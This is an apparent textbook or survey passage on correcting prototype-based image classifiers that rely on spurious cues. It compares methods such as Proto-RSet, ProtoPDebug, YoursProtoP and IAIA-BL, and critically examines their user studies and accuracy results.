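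Measures of appropriate reliance only partly solve this problem. Nicolson and colleagues counted an answer as appropriate if the person moved towards the network's estimate when it was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was worse. By this measure, 65.8 per cent of answers were appropriate without prototypes and 69.2 per cent with them. But if the network is better on 70 per cent of images, someone who always moves towards its estimate scores 70 per cent without telling good estimates from bad ones.

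Similar cases can also improve decisions by teaching people about the subject. Photographs of a dog breed show what the breed looks like, and examples of propaganda show what to look for in a sentence. People can then reach the right answer on their own, even if the network relied on something else. That is enough for someone who only wants to name the dog, but an engineer who has to decide whether the network will still work when the background changes needs to know what the network relied on.

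Decision accuracy can underestimate as well as overestimate how well people understand an explanation. For example, a person may correctly see that a network recognised a woodpecker by the tree bark but still not know the bird's species, so their accuracy at naming birds does not improve.

To separate these effects, an experiment could show two groups the same photographs with the same predicted labels. One group would see the cases the network rates as most similar, and the other would see equally clear cases of the same classes chosen by an unrelated network. If both groups decide equally well, the cases helped as reference pictures or as encouragement to accept the label. The researchers could then alter the background or hide part of the bird and ask both groups whether the network's label would change. The first group should predict the changes better if people can use evidence of how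 this network compares images, because only that group has seen such evidence.

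## Correcting a model that relies on the wrong parts or weights

An engineer who learns that a network recognises woodpeckers by tree bark could retrain it on photographs of woodpeckers away from trees. If there are no such photographs, the engineer can repair a prototype network more directly, because the bark has its own prototype with its own weight in the class score. Repair procedures differ mainly in how much human work they require, from none to a radiologist drawing outlines by hand.

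### Deleting a background prototype

Pruning prototypes is the correction that takes the least work. Chen and colleagues' automatic rule deletes prototypes of background that many species share, such as plain sky, because their nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. The rule misses background that appears mainly with one species, because the nearest patches then all come from that species. It could therefore keep a prototype of the bark behind woodpeckers, so somebody has to look at the prototypes.

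Suppose a model has four prototypes for the red-bellied woodpecker, each with a weight of 1, and a person finds that one of them shows bark. On a photograph of the bird on a trunk, the head prototype scores 6.5 and the wing prototype 4.4, as in Chen and colleagues' example. The other numbers here are invented. The bark prototype scores 5.0, and a prototype of a tail pressed against the trunk scores 3.0. On a photograph of the same bird at a garden feeder, the bark and tail prototypes score only 0.5 each. The closest rival species scores 14.0 on both photographs.

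| Version of the network | Woodpecker score, on the trunk | Woodpecker score, at the feeder |
|---|---|---|
| original | 18.9 | 11.9 |
| bark prototype deleted | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| deleted, head weight raised to 1.5 | 17.15 | 14.65 |
| deleted, tail weight raised to 2.5 | 18.4 | 12.15 |

Deletion alone makes the network less accurate. It now scores the rival slightly higher on the trunk photograph, which it used to label correctly, and it still mislabels the feeder photograph. The engineer must then adjust the remaining weights, as in the last stage of ProtoPNet's training. Raising the head's weight corrects both labels, but raising the tail's weight corrects only the trunk photograph's, because the tail prototype partly measures bark. If every training photograph shows a bird on a trunk, however, raising the tail's weight reduces the training error slightly more, because the tail prototype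 scores higher on those photographs.

### Choosing among models that fit equally well

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made this adjustment fast enough to run while a person edits the model. Their method, Proto-RSet, leaves the image layers and prototypes unchanged and gives each prototype a weight only for its own species. It finds the weights w* with the lowest training loss and approximates the loss of any other weights w by

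loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All weights whose loss is at most 10 per cent above the minimum form an ellipsoid. Deleting prototype j means keeping only the part of the ellipsoid where its weight is zero. If there is no such part, the software reports that the network cannot do without the prototype. A person can also require a minimum weight for a prototype, so the method can correct proportions as well as parts.

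To test deletion, Donnelly and colleagues pasted coloured squares into the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on them. They then asked people recruited online to delete the prototypes that showed squares. The table compares four ways of carrying out the deletions that 31 participants chose. Accuracy was measured on validation photographs, which had no squares.

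| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| penalise the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| retrain with ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Penalising the weights did not always reduce them to zero. In a separate experiment with random deletions, some "deleted" prototypes kept contributing to the class scores because the classification error outweighed the penalty.

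Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. Deleting nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet blocked the deletion of the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. The block shows only that the network could not fit its training images without this prototype, although they present it as protection against an unreasonable request. If the prototype responds to something outside the lesion, some of the network's accuracy depends on that and may not carry over to photographs from another clinic.

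### Forbidding a cue

After a deletion, the network can learn the same cue again the next time an engineer trains it. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) describe in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, therefore keeps a list of what people have rejected. It shows a person the five or ten training images that match each prototype best. If the person marks a match as background, the software cuts out the region, computes its latent vector and forbids it for one class or for all. The person can also mark good matches to keep. The network then trains further to minimise

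usual training loss + λ_f · forget + λ_r · remember

For each class, the forget term is the highest similarity score between any of its prototypes and any forbidden patch. The remember term is the negative of the lowest score between its prototypes and the patches to keep. Both terms are averaged over the classes. If a class has two prototypes that score 3.1 and 0.4 against a forbidden patch of sea, its forget term is 3.1. Training then pushes the first prototype away from the sea and leaves the second alone.

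A later version of the paper reports a test with lay people. It used 20 species that ProtoPNet tended to recognise by their background, and corrected the five worst. In each round, ten new participants said whether the marked patches showed part of the bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96 per cent of the time. Two rounds of corrections raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species. It rose by 0.26 for two species but by only 0.01 for another. The share of the prototypes' strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90.

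Bontempelli and colleagues also applied ProtoPDebug to chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19. On these images, an ordinary network relies on written annotations and other traces of how the images were made. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and F1 on images from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The improvement is large, but the starting score was very low. If the figure averages the F1 of both classes, as in one of their bird experiments, tossing a coin would score about 0.49.

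### Splitting a mixed prototype

Forbidding a prototype makes sense when it is wrong everywhere. But if it matches heads in some photographs and wings in others, neither keeping it nor forbidding it is right. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, that people find it hard to give feedback on such prototypes.

YoursProtoP, the method in *Personalized Interpretability*, splits a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two concepts. The software copies the prototype and its weights, and the person sorts the prototype's patches by concept. Each copy is assigned one concept, and further training changes only the two copies. For each sorted patch, training minimises −log(p), where p is the activation of the copy assigned to that patch's concept. Raising one copy's activation lowers the other's because PIP-Net's activations add up to a fixed total at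 each position. On patches that belong to other prototypes, an extra loss term keeps both activations below about 0.1. The last step adjusts the weights of the two copies.

On CUB, an algorithm chose and sorted ten prototypes without human help. Splitting them raised purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part, from 0.84 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent on CUB, but on computer-drawn birds it fell as the number of splits grew.

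The user study had 54 participants, 18 for each of three datasets. They first judged whether each of ten prototypes was consistent, then sorted the patches of the mixed ones, and finally judged the result of each split.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent, per cent | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Splits judged more consistent, per cent | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Agreement between participants on sorting, per cent | 89 | 87 | 50 |
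| Average time, minutes and seconds | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

An algorithm picked the ten prototypes that looked most mixed, so the first row does not describe PIP-Net's prototypes in general. The second row may be too favourable, because participants knew that the software had just acted on their own sorting, and no group rated unchanged prototypes. The low agreement on pets may mean that some of those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which a single split cannot fully separate.

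### Learning from ratings

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, called a reward model, to imitate human ratings so that people would not have to inspect every new network. Online workers saw photographs with a prototype's active area highlighted and scored each from 1 to 5, mainly for how well the area lay on the bird. They could add or subtract a point for how characteristic the body part was. Six people rated each of 700 pictures. Li and colleagues formed about 49,000 pairs from 500 of these and trained the reward model to predict which picture in each pair people had rated higher. It was right for 90 per cent of the test pairs.

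The reward model then guides three steps:

1. Move prototypes with a low reward towards nearby training patches with a higher one.
2. Replace prototypes with a very low reward, or that duplicate another, with randomly chosen patches of the same species that score well enough.
3. Retrain the network with ProtoPNet's ordinary training loss.

Moving a background prototype slightly rarely helps, because the patches nearest to it are also background. Replacing it can help more, but leaves the final weights and image layers tuned to a prototype that no longer exists. With VGG-19 as the base network, accuracy fell from 77.6 to 50.4 per cent after the first two steps, then rose to 79.6 per cent after retraining. The share of activation on the bird rose from 63 to 83 per cent after the first two steps and was 82 per cent after retraining. Final accuracy was higher than the original in five of six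 versions of the network and slightly lower in the sixth.

Part of the improvement in the explanations follows from how it is measured, since the ratings mainly reward activation on the bird. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype can be rated highly in each photograph and still switch between body parts from one photograph to the next, and that some duplicate prototypes remained. They also warn that ratings may penalise features that confuse people but help the network, such as texture.

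### Training with a specialist's outlines

Lay people can tell a bird from a branch, but they do not know which part of a mammogram matters. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, first applied ProtoPNet directly to breast lesions and found that it reached high validation accuracy by using medically irrelevant regions. A radiologist then marked the relevant edges of the lesions in 30 of their 1,136 images. A new loss term penalises two kinds of activation:

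- a prototype of the correct class responding outside the marked region
- a prototype of another class responding anywhere in the image

Barnett and colleagues report that this improved accuracy and explanations, and that the model classified the edges as accurately as an ordinary network. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a shorter paper on the same system, proposes that radiologists decide whether to trust a prediction partly by how plausible its explanation is. But the network is trained with the outlines to produce plausible maps, so a plausible map is weaker evidence that the prediction is sound.

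Bontempelli and colleagues compared outlines with forbidden patches on five bird species, three of which had coloured squares in their training photographs. Given one forbidden patch per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained on photographs without squares. The outline penalty did worse, even with outlines for every training photograph. Each outline applies to a single image, whereas a forbidden patch applies wherever the cue appears. The test suited forbidden patches, though, because identical squares are easy to cut out. Nobody could cut out and forbid the noise a scanner adds across a whole image, because it has no edges.

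### When the forbidden cue survives

Every correction that relies on people requires them to read the prototypes correctly. Someone who trusted ProtoTree's original display would have deleted many sound prototypes because it made them look like background. People can also approve a misleading prototype, such as the webbed feet.

Many participants had difficulty finding even the prototypes that showed coloured squares. Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20 of the 51 people who completed their study because they had either found at most two of the 27 prototypes that most clearly showed squares, or deleted more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. Only four people earned the bonus for finding all 27 within half an hour. The published results therefore describe the more successful participants, who deleted 81 prototypes on average. Some of the deleted prototypes outside the 27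 probably showed squares less clearly, and others were probably deleted by mistake.

Donnelly and colleagues then used the choices of one participant who had found all 27 to correct the networks, and counted the prototypes whose box still lay mostly on a square. ProtoPDebug's network had 21, or 6.3 per cent of its prototypes, and Proto-RSet's had 7, or 0.5 per cent. The participant had overlooked those seven and could still delete them, whereas another round of ProtoPDebug is not guaranteed to remove its 21. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because ProtoPDebug's network used far fewer prototypes (about 330, calculated from these figures, compared with about 1,400 for Proto-RSet).

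Counting boxes can also miss a cue that has moved to a prototype whose box lies on the bird. Proto-RSet leaves the image layers unchanged, so they still detect the squares, and it can give more weight to any remaining prototype that responds to the squares. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. Bontempelli and colleagues also froze the image layers taken from a pretrained network. In their test with natural backgrounds, the network stopped using most of the forbidden branches and sky but began to use the sea for one species.

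They also found that projection pulled prototypes back towards misleading cues, so they switched it off. This protects the correction, but the displayed crops become post-hoc illustrations, which are less reliable evidence for the next round of feedback.

A stronger test is to measure accuracy on photographs that lack the cue. Donnelly and colleagues' validation photographs had no squares, so a network that had switched from squares to birds should have become more accurate on them. With Proto-RSet, accuracy fell by half a point, probably because the method chose the new weights using training photographs that still contained the squares. With ProtoPDebug, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, but the standard deviation across participants was 10.4 points, so some corrected networks were considerably worse than the original.
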